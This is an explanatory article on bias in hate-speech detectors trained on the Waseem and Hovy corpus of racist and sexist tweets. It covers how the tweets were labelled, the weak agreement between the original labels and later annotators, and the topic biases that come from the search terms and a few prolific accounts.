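# Bias in hate-speech detectors trained on the Waseem and Hovy corpus of racist and sexist tweets

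## What is the Waseem and Hovy corpus, and how does a detector learn from it?

The Waseem and Hovy corpus is a set of 16,914 English-language tweets, each labelled as racism, sexism or neither. Dirk Hovy and Zeerak Waseem (now Zeerak Talat), then a student researcher at the University of Copenhagen, published it in 2016. Researchers have since used it to train and test many hate-speech detectors, also called classifiers, which are programs that assign a text to a class such as racist, sexist or neither.

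The labels matter to people who never saw the corpus, because a detector extends them to new text. When somebody posts a remark about Islam or a television cook, the detector classifies it based on how a few people judged other tweets a decade ago. If those people misjudged a kind of tweet, the detector will tend to misjudge it too, whoever posts it. No public source shows a social-media platform running a detector trained on this corpus, so the detector's faults are weak evidence of what any platform does. But models that anyone can download have been trained on the labels.

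For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), Waseem and Hovy gathered 136,052 tweets over two months, using search terms they expected to turn up hate speech. They labelled about one in eight of these using a written list of criteria, and an outside annotator (a person who assigns labels) reviewed the labels. The labelled set contains 3,383 sexist tweets (20%), 1,972 racist tweets (12%) and 11,559 that are neither (68%).

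### Shrinking copies

Waseem and Hovy released a list of labeled tweet IDs, the numbers by which Twitter (now X) identifies each post, without the text of the tweets. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017) explains that under Twitter's terms, anyone who passed on downloadable Twitter data could share only the IDs of tweets or users. A researcher who wants the text has to request each tweet from Twitter by its ID, and can't get it if the author has deleted the tweet or Twitter has suspended the account.

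The released list held 16,907 tweet IDs, seven fewer than the paper's count. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, retrieved 16,172 tweets in May 2017. By late 2018, Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, could recover only 14,949. Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024), in *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing*, found 10,370.

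Evans and colleagues found only 12 of the 1,970 tweets labelled racism on the released list. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 1,920 of the missing ones. A handful of accounts had written nearly all the tweets in this class, so a few suspensions removed almost all of it. Evans and colleagues dropped the racism label and used the remaining tweets as a dataset about sexism. Two research groups that both name this corpus may therefore have trained on rather different tweets, and a group that downloads it from Twitter now can learn next to nothing about racism from it.

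### From a tweet to a label

Supervised learning means fitting a program to examples that people have labelled. For example, a simplified detector that only separates sexist tweets from all others might be given the invented tweet "Kat cooks so well".

The program first turns the text into features, which are properties it can record as numbers. Features can be whole words or character n-grams, which are runs of neighbouring characters. For example, "Kat" yields k, a, t, ka, at and kat. The tweet becomes a long row of ones and zeros that records which features occur in it. The row does not record tone or the surrounding conversation.

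Each feature has a weight, a number that pushes the verdict towards "sexist" if it is positive and away from it if it is negative. Suppose that, partway through training, "kat" weighs 1.2, "ka" 0.6, "cook" −0.3 and "well" −0.5, that every other run weighs nothing, and that each sum starts at −0.8. The tweet's score is then

z = −0.8 + 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2

The detector uses logistic regression, which converts the score z into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Here p is 0.55, which is above one half, so the detector labels the compliment sexist.

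Training adjusts the weights using the annotator's label, y, which is 1 for "sexist" and 0 for anything else. Every weight whose feature occurs in the tweet changes by η(y − p), where η is a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of "kat" would fall from 1.2 to 1.145 if the annotator had marked this tweet as harmless. Changing only the label to "sexist" would instead raise the weight to 1.245, and would raise the weight of "well" too.

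The program repeats this over thousands of tweets until the weights settle. For every feature, such as "kat", the predicted probabilities of sexism over all the training tweets that contain it then add up to exactly the number of those tweets that annotators labelled sexist. The match is only approximate when the program also penalises large weights, as most do. So if annotators called 80% of the "kat" tweets sexist, the detector gives those tweets an 80% chance of being sexist on average, whatever the annotators' reasons. A detector with three classes works in much the same way, with a set of weights for each class, and picks the class with the highest score.

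### How to read the error figures

Researchers judge a detector by comparing its output with labels it did not train on. For example, they might give it 1,000 new tweets, 100 of which annotators consider harmful, and it would either flag each tweet or let it pass.

| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators say harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Annotators say harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
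| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of harmful tweets that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71. It is low if either one is low, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. The false positive rate is the share of harmless tweets that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The flag rate is the share of all tweets that it flags, here 125 of 1,000, or 12.5%.

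Precision depends heavily on how common harmful tweets are, which is easy to overlook when a detector is scored on a corpus like this one. About 32% of the Waseem and Hovy tweets carry a racism or sexism label. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) cites a common assumption that only about 1% of social media content is hate speech. If 10 of the 1,000 tweets above were harmful and the detector kept its recall of 80% and its false positive rate of 5%, it would flag 8 harmful tweets and about 50 harmless ones, so its precision would fall from 64% to 14%.

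The flag rate is the crudest of these measures, but it needs no labels, so researchers use it in studies of dialect, where they run a detector over large numbers of unlabelled tweets. A higher flag rate for one group of tweets can come from more false alarms or from more tweets that really do fit the class, and researchers cannot distinguish these causes from the rate alone.

The dialect in most of these studies is African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English with its own vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, point out that not all African Americans use AAE and not all of its users are African American, although using it suggests some closeness to African American communities. A finding about tweets in AAE is therefore about a way of writing, and drawing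 conclusions about people from it requires a further inference.

### What the original detector learned

Waseem and Hovy trained a logistic regression classifier on runs of one to four characters from each tweet and its author's profile description. They tested it with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Character runs alone gave an F1 of 73.89 out of 100, with precision of 72.87 and recall of 77.75. (The F1 is lower than the harmonic mean of precision and recall, presumably because all three are averages over classes or test rounds.) Whole words gave an F1 of only 64.58. Adding the author's gender to the character runs raised the F1 to 73.93, which was not a statistically significant gain. They guessed gender from names and pronouns and could establish it for only about half the users. Adding location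 or text length lowered the F1.

Waseem and Hovy attribute the advantage of characters over words to sparseness, because most words occur in very few tweets, while short runs of characters recur often. Short runs also match across related forms. For example, "sexi" occurs in "sexist", "sexism" and the hashtag "#notsexist", so a detector that uses it treats an accusation, a complaint and a denial as the same evidence.

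The paper also lists the twenty character runs with the greatest weight for each class, which are more informative about the detector than its F1 score. For sexism, the top five are "xist", "sexi", "ka", "sex" and "kat". Kat was a contestant on *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking programme that many of the tweets discuss. Lower entries include "fem", "wom", "girl" and pieces of a gendered slur. For racism, the list starts with "sl", "sla", "slam" and "isla", and later includes "musl", "usli" and "slim", all fragments of "Islam" or "Muslim". Some entries are single letters, most of which appear in "Islam".

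None of the entries in the racism list comes from a racial slur. Waseem and Hovy noted that they all come from normal terms that users had turned to hostile use. That is a fair description of the tweets, but the weights reflect only that the terms occurred in tweets with the racism label. A tweet that uses the same terms without hostility is therefore pushed just as strongly toward that label. The weight for "kat" in the toy example above was plausible.

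Klubička and Fernández had to guess at several steps when they tried to reproduce the score of 73.89, because the original paper does not state which implementation of logistic regression it used, whether the features were rescaled, or how the program encoded the character runs. They reached 0.71, compared with the original 0.74, on a slightly smaller copy of the data, and took this as a sign that the result is stable. Davidson and colleagues built a similar detector on words and short phrases and published its scores for each class on tweets held out of training.

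The detector did best on tweets that were neither racist nor sexist, with an F1 of 0.86. For racism the F1 was 0.76, from a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.79. Sexism had the lowest F1, 0.71. The detector found 73% of the sexist tweets, and 69% of the tweets it labeled sexist had that label in the corpus. The test tweets came from the same collection as the training data, covered the same subjects and were often by the same people, which made them easier to classify than tweets from elsewhere would be.

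### Where the labels went

Few other hate-speech datasets existed when the corpus was published in 2016. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed 75 hate-speech datasets in eight languages, including this one, and found that every dataset from 2016 was in English; by 2023 the English share had fallen to 39%. Waseem and Hovy's paper had 189 citations by January 2019, according to Arango and colleagues. In 2026 it was one of three papers from 2016 to receive a Test-of-Time award from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2026), the main scholarly society for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The University of Edinburgh, in *Informatics research recognised with two ACL Test of Time Awards* (2026), credits the paper with helping to bring research on hate speech into the field.

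Other researchers first used the corpus as a benchmark, a shared test on which research groups compete. By 2018, two groups using neural networks had reported F1 scores of 93 and 94, about 20 points above the original detector. Arango and colleagues reran both systems and found that test data had leaked into the training. Badjatiya and colleagues had derived their features from the whole corpus, including the test tweets, a fault that Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues also noticed in *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019). Agrawal and Awekar had made extra copies of the hateful tweets to balance the classes before splitting the data, so copies of one tweet could land in both the training and test sets. With these errors fixed, the average F1 over the three classes fell from 93.1 to 73.1 for Badjatiya and colleagues' system and from 94.5 to 79.6 for Agrawal and Awekar's. The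 copies of the corpus differ, and the ways of averaging may too, but much of the apparent progress since 2016 seems to have come from the leaks.

The tweets also went into new datasets about sexism, though not always with their original labels. For *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) built a set of definitions from psychologists' questionnaires on sexist attitudes and had crowdworkers use them to label old and new tweets, including some from Waseem and Hovy. A 2017 dataset of "benevolent" and "hostile" sexism by Jha and Mamidi looks like it reused all the tweets that Waseem and Hovy's released ID list labels as sexism. Its hostile part has exactly the same number, 3,378, though a matching count doesn't prove they are the same tweets. Evans and colleagues merged Jha and Mamidi's dataset with Waseem and Hovy's, so if the two do overlap, they counted many of the tweets twice.

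Waseem's labels reached downloadable software through merged datasets. In *Deep Learning Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Aluru, Mathew and colleagues (2020) combined six English datasets and reduced all labels to "hate speech" or "normal". One of the six is a set of 6,304 tweets from Waseem's public repository. Besides the main corpus, the repository holds a smaller set that Waseem published later in 2016, which includes relabelled tweets from the main corpus. Only 12% of the 6,304 tweets are labelled as hate, compared with 32% in the main corpus, so Aluru and colleagues probably used the smaller set. *HateDay* (2024), a study of hate speech across one day on Twitter, used an English detector from their project as a point of comparison.

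Another family of models was certainly trained on tweets from the main corpus. Antypas and Camacho-Collados, of the Cardiff NLP research group, merged 13 datasets into a collection of 83,230 tweets, trained language models on it and published the best ones under the group's name, cardiffnlp. The model that separates hate from everything else was last updated in February 2025, according to Hugging Face, the website that distributes the models. The Waseem and Hovy corpus is one of the 13 datasets, under the abbreviation HSHP. The collection includes only 1,924 of its tweets, because many had vanished from Twitter and because the two researchers removed near-duplicates and left out the tweets that Samory and colleagues had relabelled. Of the 1,924, 1,489 are labelled as sexist, 9 as racist and 426 as not hateful.

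The surviving tweets make up about 2% of the merged collection, but where the collection sorts hate by target, they supply nearly a fifth of the 7,938 tweets in the sexism class. Their labels also differ a good deal from what other annotators have counted as hateful. When Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained a language model on a different dataset, *Measuring Hate Speech*, and tested it on the HSHP tweets, it scored an average F1 of 28.6. A program that calls every tweet hateful would have scored 44.

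## Who decided which tweets were racist or sexist, and would others have agreed?

Waseem and Hovy wrote the criteria for racism and sexism, labelled the tweets themselves, and had one other person check some of the labels. When other people later judged some of the same tweets, they found much less sexism in them.

### The eleven criteria

People differ in how much hate speech they have seen and how well they recognise it, and many hateful tweets contain no slur. Waseem and Hovy therefore drew up eleven criteria and counted a tweet as offensive if it met any one of them. The table paraphrases the criteria and adds what an annotator has to decide when applying them.

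| | The tweet | The annotator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | contains a racial or sexist slur | whether quoting a slur counts as using it |
| 2 | attacks a minority | where criticism turns into attack |
| 3 | tries to silence a minority | what the author was trying to do |
| 4 | criticises a minority without a "well founded argument" | whether the argument is any good |
| 5 | promotes hate speech or violent crime indirectly | what the author implies |
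| 6 | criticises a minority by means of a straw man | what the minority really thinks |
| 7 | misrepresents the truth, or distorts views on a minority with unfounded claims | what the facts are |
| 8 | supports a "problematic" hashtag | which hashtags are problematic |
| 9 | stereotypes a minority negatively | whether the remark is about a group or one person |
| 10 | defends xenophobia or sexism | whether the view defended is xenophobic or sexist |
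| 11 | is ambiguous, is on a topic that meets another criterion, and comes from an account with an offensive screen name | whether the name is offensive and the tweet ambiguous |

The criterion about slurs is the easiest to apply, but even it does not distinguish using a slur from quoting one. Klubička and Fernández, who call the criteria "quite broad and open to interpretation", noticed that users who quoted a hateful tweet were also labelled hateful, including some who were arguing against it. About 30% of the hate tweets in their copy of the corpus, or some 1,500, contain "RT", which indicates a retweet. They do not report how many of these were objections.

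Criterion 4 makes the label depend on the quality of a tweet's argument, although tweets were then limited to 140 characters. For example, the invented tweet "Religious schools shouldn't separate boys and girls" criticises a practice of some religious minorities without giving an argument, so a strict annotator could call it offensive. An annotator who shares the opinion might think the argument is too obvious to need stating.

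The rule about hashtags is partly circular, because Waseem and Hovy define a problematic hashtag as one that meets one or more of the other criteria. They give #BanIslam as an example and concede that such hashtags are much harder to identify than most of what the list covers. An annotator has to judge a hashtag of only a word or two by the same standards as a tweet, and then judge whether the tweet's author supports it or is complaining about it.

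Under criterion 11, the same ambiguous remark about Islam can be labelled racist or harmless depending on the screen name of the account that posted it. It is often reasonable to consider who is speaking, but Klubička and Fernández point out that an account with an anti-Islam name wrote most of the tweets labelled racist, so this criterion may have decided many of those labels. The original detector did not use screen names, so if an ambiguous tweet was labelled racist because of the name, the detector could only learn to associate the label with the remark itself.

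Waseem and Hovy derived their criteria partly from "common sense" and partly from an essay by Peggy McIntosh, an American women's studies scholar. *White Privilege* (McIntosh, 1989) lists 26 things she could count on as a white person but which, as far as she could see, her African American colleagues mostly could not. For example, she could go shopping without being followed or harassed, and nobody ever asked her to speak for her whole race. Waseem and Hovy read such privileges as giving white people importance, an audience and safety, and negated them to form criteria. They do not match each criterion to a privilege, but silencing a minority, for instance, is roughly the opposite of having an audience.

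McIntosh's essay is an odd basis for a labelling manual. In notes for people who teach it, she asks them to keep its lists in their autobiographical context and says they are not "check lists". The essay is also about race, and in it she warns that because racism and sexism differ, the advantages associated with them should not be treated as the same. Yet the corpus has more sexism labels than racism labels, and six of the eleven criteria protect "a minority", a term that fits women only in the sense that they have less power. These problems don't make the criteria wrong, since, as Klubička and Fernández note, most researchers' idea of hate speech includes attacks on a group and abuse aimed at its characteristics. But they do mean that the annotators had to interpret the criteria a good deal before applying them to a tweet about a cooking programme.

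People given a written definition of hate speech may still disagree on how to apply it. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Roß, Rist and colleagues (2016) asked two groups of internet users to judge potentially hateful messages about the European refugee crisis, and showed a definition to only one group. Those who saw it shifted their own opinions somewhat towards it, but their ratings were no more reliable, and reliability was very low overall. Roß and colleagues concluded that annotators need more detailed instructions. Waseem and Hovy's list is more detailed than a one-line definition, so it might produce more reliable ratings, but testing that would require comparing the ratings of people who applied it independently.

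### What the reviewer checked

Waseem and Hovy brought in an outside annotator to reduce any bias in their own labels. She was a 25-year-old woman studying gender studies, whom they describe as a "non-activist feminist". According to Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, she reviewed only the tweets they had labelled as hate speech, although the original paper gives the impression that she reviewed every label. She could therefore remove a label she thought unjustified, but could not catch a racist or sexist tweet that Waseem and Hovy had missed.

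The original paper reports an agreement of κ = 0.84. Kappa compares how often two annotators agree with how often they would agree by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of tweets on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own proportions of each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.84 looks high.

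But kappa measures the reliability of labels only if the annotators work independently, and the reviewer was checking labels the authors had already assigned. The 0.84 therefore reflects how often she let those labels stand. A reviewer has to actively disagree with a label to change it, whereas an unsure annotator starting from scratch might well choose a different one.

It also matters which tweets went into the calculation, and Waseem and Hovy do not specify this or the number of labels that she changed. If they used the whole corpus and counted every unreviewed "neither" as agreement, a kappa of 0.84 would correspond to about 1,200 rejected labels. Roughly 1,000 of those would be sexism labels, or 30% of the class. If they used only the reviewed tweets, it would correspond to about 440 rejected labels. (Both estimates treat the published class sizes as the authors' own labels.)

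Later researchers have described the procedure in different ways. *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) repeats the 0.84 as inter-annotator agreement, without qualification. A table in *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019) lists the corpus as having one annotator per tweet, which is closer to what happened. Nobody can recompute the figure from the public files, because Waseem and Hovy released only one annotation for each tweet ID. In *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021) recommend finding biased annotators by measuring how well each one agrees with the others, but note that this is impossible for most datasets because only the final label is published.

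The direction of the reviewer's changes is more informative than the kappa. Of the labels she changed, 98% became "neither" and the rest became racism. Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements. Waseem and Hovy explain that most of the disputed tweets depended on missing context, and that in many such cases they preferred the sexism label and she did not.

The authors give two examples, both from viewers of *My Kitchen Rules* (#MKR). One tweet reads "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR". The authors called it sexist and the reviewer did not. The tweet mentions a dessert but no woman or group, so it is hard to see which of the eleven criteria it meets. The authors knew the programme often prompted sexist tweets about its female contestants, and may have read the complaint as part of a campaign against one of them. In the other tweet, a viewer tells a contestant that everyone else has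 fought hard too and "It's not just you, Kat". The authors thought this singled out a woman, while the reviewer read it as a remark about how hard the competitors had worked, not about gender.

Her reading seems more natural for anyone who has only the text. The authors' reading could still be right if, for example, the same viewers never spoke to male contestants this way, but the tweet alone wouldn't show that. The original paper also leaves open whose label went into the corpus when the two sides disagreed.

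### Activists and crowdworkers

Later in 2016, Waseem compared how two groups separately labelled 6,909 tweets from the same collection of about 136,000. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled them first, using the eleven criteria. Crowdworkers from CrowdFlower, a website that paid people for small tasks, then labelled the same tweets. Waseem added the label "both", reasoning that racism and sexism together can amount to a distinct form of oppression.

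Bender and Friedman (2018), who got the details from Waseem, report in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* that the 16 activists were 13 women and 3 men aged between 20 and 40. Eleven gave their ethnicity as white European, and only one had English as a native language, alongside Danish. Through activism and their own reading, they had learned about gender studies and critical race theory, which studies how institutions maintain racial inequality. The 1,065 crowdworkers came mainly from Europe and the Americas, and Waseem did not select them in any way.

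| Who labelled | Racism | Sexism | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | 1.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% | 84.2% |
| Crowdworkers, majority vote | 5.8% | 19.0% | 1.5% | 71.9% |
| Crowdworkers, unanimous tweets only | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.1% | 85.2% |
| Waseem and Hovy, on their own corpus | 11.7% | 20.0% | – | 68.3% |

Waseem's table mistakenly gives 22.6% instead of 20.0% for sexism in the original corpus, which makes the shares in that row add up to more than 100%. The bottom row covers a largely different set of tweets, so only the other rows compare people's judgements of the same tweets.

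The crowd majority found hate speech in many more tweets than the activists did. *Hate Speech, Abusive Language, and Things We Lose in the Fire* (Talat, 2018), a talk given under Waseem's present surname, reports the raw counts. The crowd majority put 1,818 tweets in one of the hateful classes, and the activists put 1,051 there. For racism alone, the counts were 401 and 98.

Most of the difference comes from tweets on which the crowd was split. The crowdworkers were unanimous on 5,303 tweets, about 77% of the total, and called 787 of these hateful. Subtracting the unanimous tweets from those with a majority label leaves 1,486 decided by a divided vote, and the majority called 1,031 of those hateful. Divided votes also produced 364 of the 401 racism labels.

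The agreement figures fit this pattern. Kappa was 0.57 among the crowdworkers. It was only 0.34 between the activists and the crowd majority, but rose to 0.70 on the tweets where the crowd was unanimous. Waseem concluded that crowdworkers can produce fairly good labels if researchers keep only the unanimous ones, and suggested that experts concentrate on the rest, which would save them a lot of work. The 0.70 overstates how well the two groups agree, though, because dropping the tweets that split the crowd also drops most of the hard cases.

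The comparison has some other weaknesses. Activists could skip tweets they were unsure about, and the crowdworkers never saw the skipped tweets, which probably raised all the agreement figures. Waseem gave the activists the eleven criteria but does not mention giving them to the crowdworkers, so the two groups may have disagreed about the rules as well as the tweets. Waseem also treated the activists as a single annotator to protect their privacy. The study therefore has no figure for agreement among the activists, and some of the gap between them and the crowdworkers could come from activists disagreeing with each other.

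Even so, the study became a standard reference for the idea that labels depend on who assigns them. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) cites it as evidence that annotators' values and experience influence what they count as abuse.

### How agreement of 97% can give a kappa of 0.14

Waseem and Hovy had already labelled 2,876 of the 6,909 tweets for the original corpus. Davidson and colleagues, who later trained a detector on the new labels, describe the relabelling as an attempt to deal with possible bias. Waseem says the overlap was a side effect of the order in which the database returned the tweets. The overlap is still the most direct test of whether other people would have given the same labels. The mean kappa between the original labels and those of the new groups was 0.14. In the vast majority of disagreements, Waseem and Hovy had found hate speech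 and the new annotators had not.

Annotators can agree about most tweets and still have a kappa this low. Waseem does not publish the full table of agreements, but an invented one with the right totals shows how this can happen. The invented table merges racism and sexism into "hateful".

| | New annotators: hateful | New annotators: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: hateful | 8 | 88 | 96 |
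| Waseem and Hovy: neither | 5 | 2,775 | 2,780 |
| Total | 13 | 2,863 | 2,876 |

The two sides agree on 8 + 2,775 = 2,783 tweets, so p_o = 2,783 / 2,876 = 0.9677, or 96.8%. For chance agreement, multiply the two sides' shares for each label and add the results:

p_e = (96/2,876 × 13/2,876) + (2,780/2,876 × 2,863/2,876) = 0.0002 + 0.9623 = 0.9624 (before rounding the terms)

Two people who handed out "neither" this often would agree on 96.2% of tweets without reading any of them. Kappa is then

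κ = (0.9677 − 0.9624) / (1 − 0.9624) = 0.14

The annotators could have improved on chance by at most 3.76 percentage points, and they improved on it by about half a point. Nearly all the agreement is about tweets that nobody found hateful. In this table, the new annotators confirm 8 of the 96 tweets that Waseem and Hovy found hateful. Other tables also give the published figure of 0.14, but if nearly all the disagreements run in the direction that Waseem reports, the number confirmed must be around 7 to 10. The published figure is an average over several groups, so individual groups may have confirmed more or fewer.

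The rarity of hateful tweets is not the main reason kappa is low here, although statisticians sometimes object that kappa is too harsh when one class is rare. If the new annotators had confirmed and added hateful labels at the same rates in a corpus where 32% of the tweets were hateful, as in the full Waseem and Hovy corpus, raw agreement would drop to 71% and kappa would be 0.11.

A better reason for caution is that the overlapping tweets are unrepresentative of the corpus. At the corpus's usual rate, about 910 of the 2,876 tweets would have been labelled hateful, but only 96 were, 95 as sexist and one as racist. The test therefore covers fewer than 3% of the sexism labels and provides almost no evidence about the racism labels.

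### Were the labels too broad, or did later annotators lack context?

One explanation for the low agreement is that Waseem and Hovy applied the sexism label too widely. The reviewer's changes support this, and so does the fact that the activists applied the label less often, even though they used the same criteria and cared at least as much about sexism. The other explanation is that the later annotators missed sexism that only somebody familiar with the surrounding conversation could see. Waseem and Hovy had spent months with the collection and knew which contestants the viewers of *My Kitchen Rules* were attacking. Somebody who saw only a single tweet about lemon tarts would not know it was part of those attacks.

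In a larger test, Samory and colleagues had five crowdworkers judge each of 678 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled sexist. The crowdworkers first had to pass a test on the questionnaire-based definitions, and a tweet counted as sexist if at least three of the five found its content or phrasing sexist. Only 278 of the tweets (41%) met that threshold. The crowdworkers also judged 678 tweets from the "neither" class and found just 8 of them sexist.

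These counts give a kappa of about 0.40. That is well above 0.14, which suggests that the 95 sexist tweets in Waseem's overlap were unusually disputable and that the corpus as a whole is labelled more reliably. The result is still poor for the sexism class, in which most of the sampled labels failed. The "neither" labels did much better, which is reassuring because the outside reviewer never looked at them, although this test covered only sexism.

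Samory and colleagues describe most of the tweets in the sexism class as mislabelled, and think that earlier annotators often confused rudeness with sexism. One of their examples begins "I really hope Kat gets hit by a bus". The tweet is a vicious attack on a woman, but nothing in it suggests that its author hates her because she is a woman.

However, "mislabelled" is a strong word for a disagreement between two definitions. The crowdworkers followed different rules from Waseem and Hovy's, and they too saw each tweet in isolation. Their form had an option for content that might be sexist but was impossible to judge without context, and choosing it did not count as a vote for sexism. Samory and colleagues acknowledge that whether people find a remark sexist depends partly on who makes it, whom it addresses and its apparent intent. For example, a viewer who wished only female contestants under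 a bus would look different from one who wished it on everybody.

Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets*, looked for tweets with similar wording but different labels. They combined Waseem's two datasets, trained five classifiers on them and picked out the tweets that at least three got wrong. For each of these, they found the tweet with the most similar wording. For slightly more than half of the misclassified sexism tweets, the closest match was labelled "neither". These pairs don't by themselves show inconsistent labelling, because a classifier that relies on wording will tend to fail on tweets whose closest match has a different label. The method would therefore find many such pairs even if every label were right. Combining the datasets also mixes any inconsistency within Waseem and Hovy's labels with disagreement between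 their labels and the later annotators' labels.

There may be no single correct label for some of these tweets. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) doubt that a fully accurate and complete breakdown of hate speech exists, and argue for recording different annotators' perspectives instead of merging them into one verdict. For the tweet about lemon tarts, a record that two people said "sexist" and one said "neither" would be more useful than either label alone.

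On balance, the evidence suggests that the sexism label was too broad for tweets read on their own. The reviewer, the activists and Samory and colleagues' crowdworkers had different backgrounds and did not all use the same rules, but their disagreements with the original labels were mostly in the same direction. These comparisons cannot show that Waseem and Hovy were wrong about what a particular viewer meant. Annotators would need to see the surrounding conversations to judge that, and many of the tweets have since disappeared.

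Which explanation is right makes little difference to a detector that has no record of the conversation. Even if the tweet about lemon tarts was part of a sexist campaign, a detector trained on its label would only learn to associate words like "horrible" and "#MKR" with sexism.

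## How did search terms and a few accounts shape what the labels mean?

A detector can connect a word with a label only if the corpus contains tweets with that word. Seventeen search terms and three very active accounts largely determined which tweets the corpus includes. Most of the tweets labelled racist are one account's posts about Islam. Two accounts posted most of the tweets labelled sexist, and viewers of a cooking programme posted many of the rest.

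### The search terms

Waseem and Hovy started by searching Twitter by hand for common slurs and for terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. From the results they picked out terms that often occurred in hateful tweets, and also noted a few prolific users. They then collected English tweets through Twitter's public search service, using these 17 terms:

| Subject | Search terms |
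|---|---|
| A television programme | "MKR" (*My Kitchen Rules*) |
| Feminism and quarrels about it | "feminazi", "sjw" (social justice warrior, a jeer at activists), "WomenAgainstFeminism", "notallmen", "blameonenotall", "gamergate" (a 2014 campaign against women in video games) |
| Islam, Arabs and Israel | "islam terrorism", "arab terror", "jsil" (a hashtag likening Israel to Islamic State) |
| Race and migration | the n-word, "immigrant", "asian drive" |
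| Complaints that others play the victim | "race card", "racecard", "victim card", "victimcard" |

A few of these terms are insults, but most name topics people argue about. Waseem and Hovy saw this as an advantage, because searching for such a term returns harmless tweets as well as hateful ones. For example, the corpus includes a tweet, labelled neither racist nor sexist, in which someone objects that banning Muslims from entering a country "doesn't solve anything". With enough tweets like that, a detector could learn that the word "Muslims" alone is weak evidence that a tweet is hateful.

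The most frequent words in each class give an idea of what kinds of tweets were collected. In the sexism class, "#mkr" and "kat" come from viewers attacking the programme's female contestants, while "not", "sexist", "call" and "#notsexist" come from people who say they are not sexist or dare others to call them sexist. "Women", "girls" and "female" are also among the most frequent words.

The racism class is mostly about Islam. Its ten most frequent words are "islam", "muslims", "muslim", "mohammed", "religion", "isis", "jews", "prophet", "#islam" and "not". In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) sorted the tweets by subject using a statistical model built on Wikipedia discussions. The largest group of racist tweets, 32% of the class, fell under a topic whose leading words include "jewish", "islam" and "israel".

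Nobody seems to have counted the anti-Black tweets in the racist class, but there can't be many. The n-word was one of the search terms, yet no word for Black people is among the class's ten most frequent words. An account called "Vile Islam" wrote all but about 30 of the surviving racist tweets. Some anti-Black tweets do exist, such as one reproduced by Mishra and colleagues, which claims that Black people murder at six times the rate of white people. But a detector trained on this corpus learns from almost no examples of racism against Black people, whose dialect later studies of these detectors examine.

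### Commentators and football

Topic bias is a link between a subject and a label that exists only because of how somebody collected the tweets. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, looked for it in six datasets. They merged all the hateful classes into one, "abuse", and ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a class occur together than they would by chance:

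PMI(word, abuse) = log₂ [ P(word and abuse) / (P(word) × P(abuse)) ]

A word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the abusive label measures how the share of abuse among tweets containing the word compares with the share among all tweets. Suppose 32% of all tweets are abusive. If 32% of the tweets containing "today" are abusive, the PMI of "today" is log₂(0.32/0.32) = 0, so the word is uninformative. If 95% of the tweets containing "football" are abusive, its PMI is log₂(0.95/0.32) = 1.57, close to the maximum of 1.64 for a word that occurs only in abusive tweets.

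In the Waseem and Hovy corpus, the ten words with the highest PMI are "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". Hardly any are abusive. In a Twitter dataset that Founta and colleagues collected almost at random, the top ten are swear words, slurs and insults. Wiegand and colleagues explain that the Waseem and Hovy corpus contains many tweets about women in sport, especially about whether women are fit to commentate on football, and that these tweets are very often sexist.

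Researchers trained a detector on the corpus and ran it on 500 new tweets, chosen at random from tweets that mention "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were.

So the detector flagged 350 tweets in a sample with at most 25 abusive ones. Even if it caught all 25, its precision was 7% (25/350), and it flagged 325 of the 475 harmless tweets, a false positive rate of 68%. (As worded, the 5% could also refer only to the flagged tweets, in which case precision was at most 5%.) The same kind of detector had a precision of 81% when tested on the corpus itself. The football tweets are a deliberately hard case, so 68% is not the false positive rate for Twitter as a whole. But people talk about football a lot, and posting about a match is no reason to be flagged.

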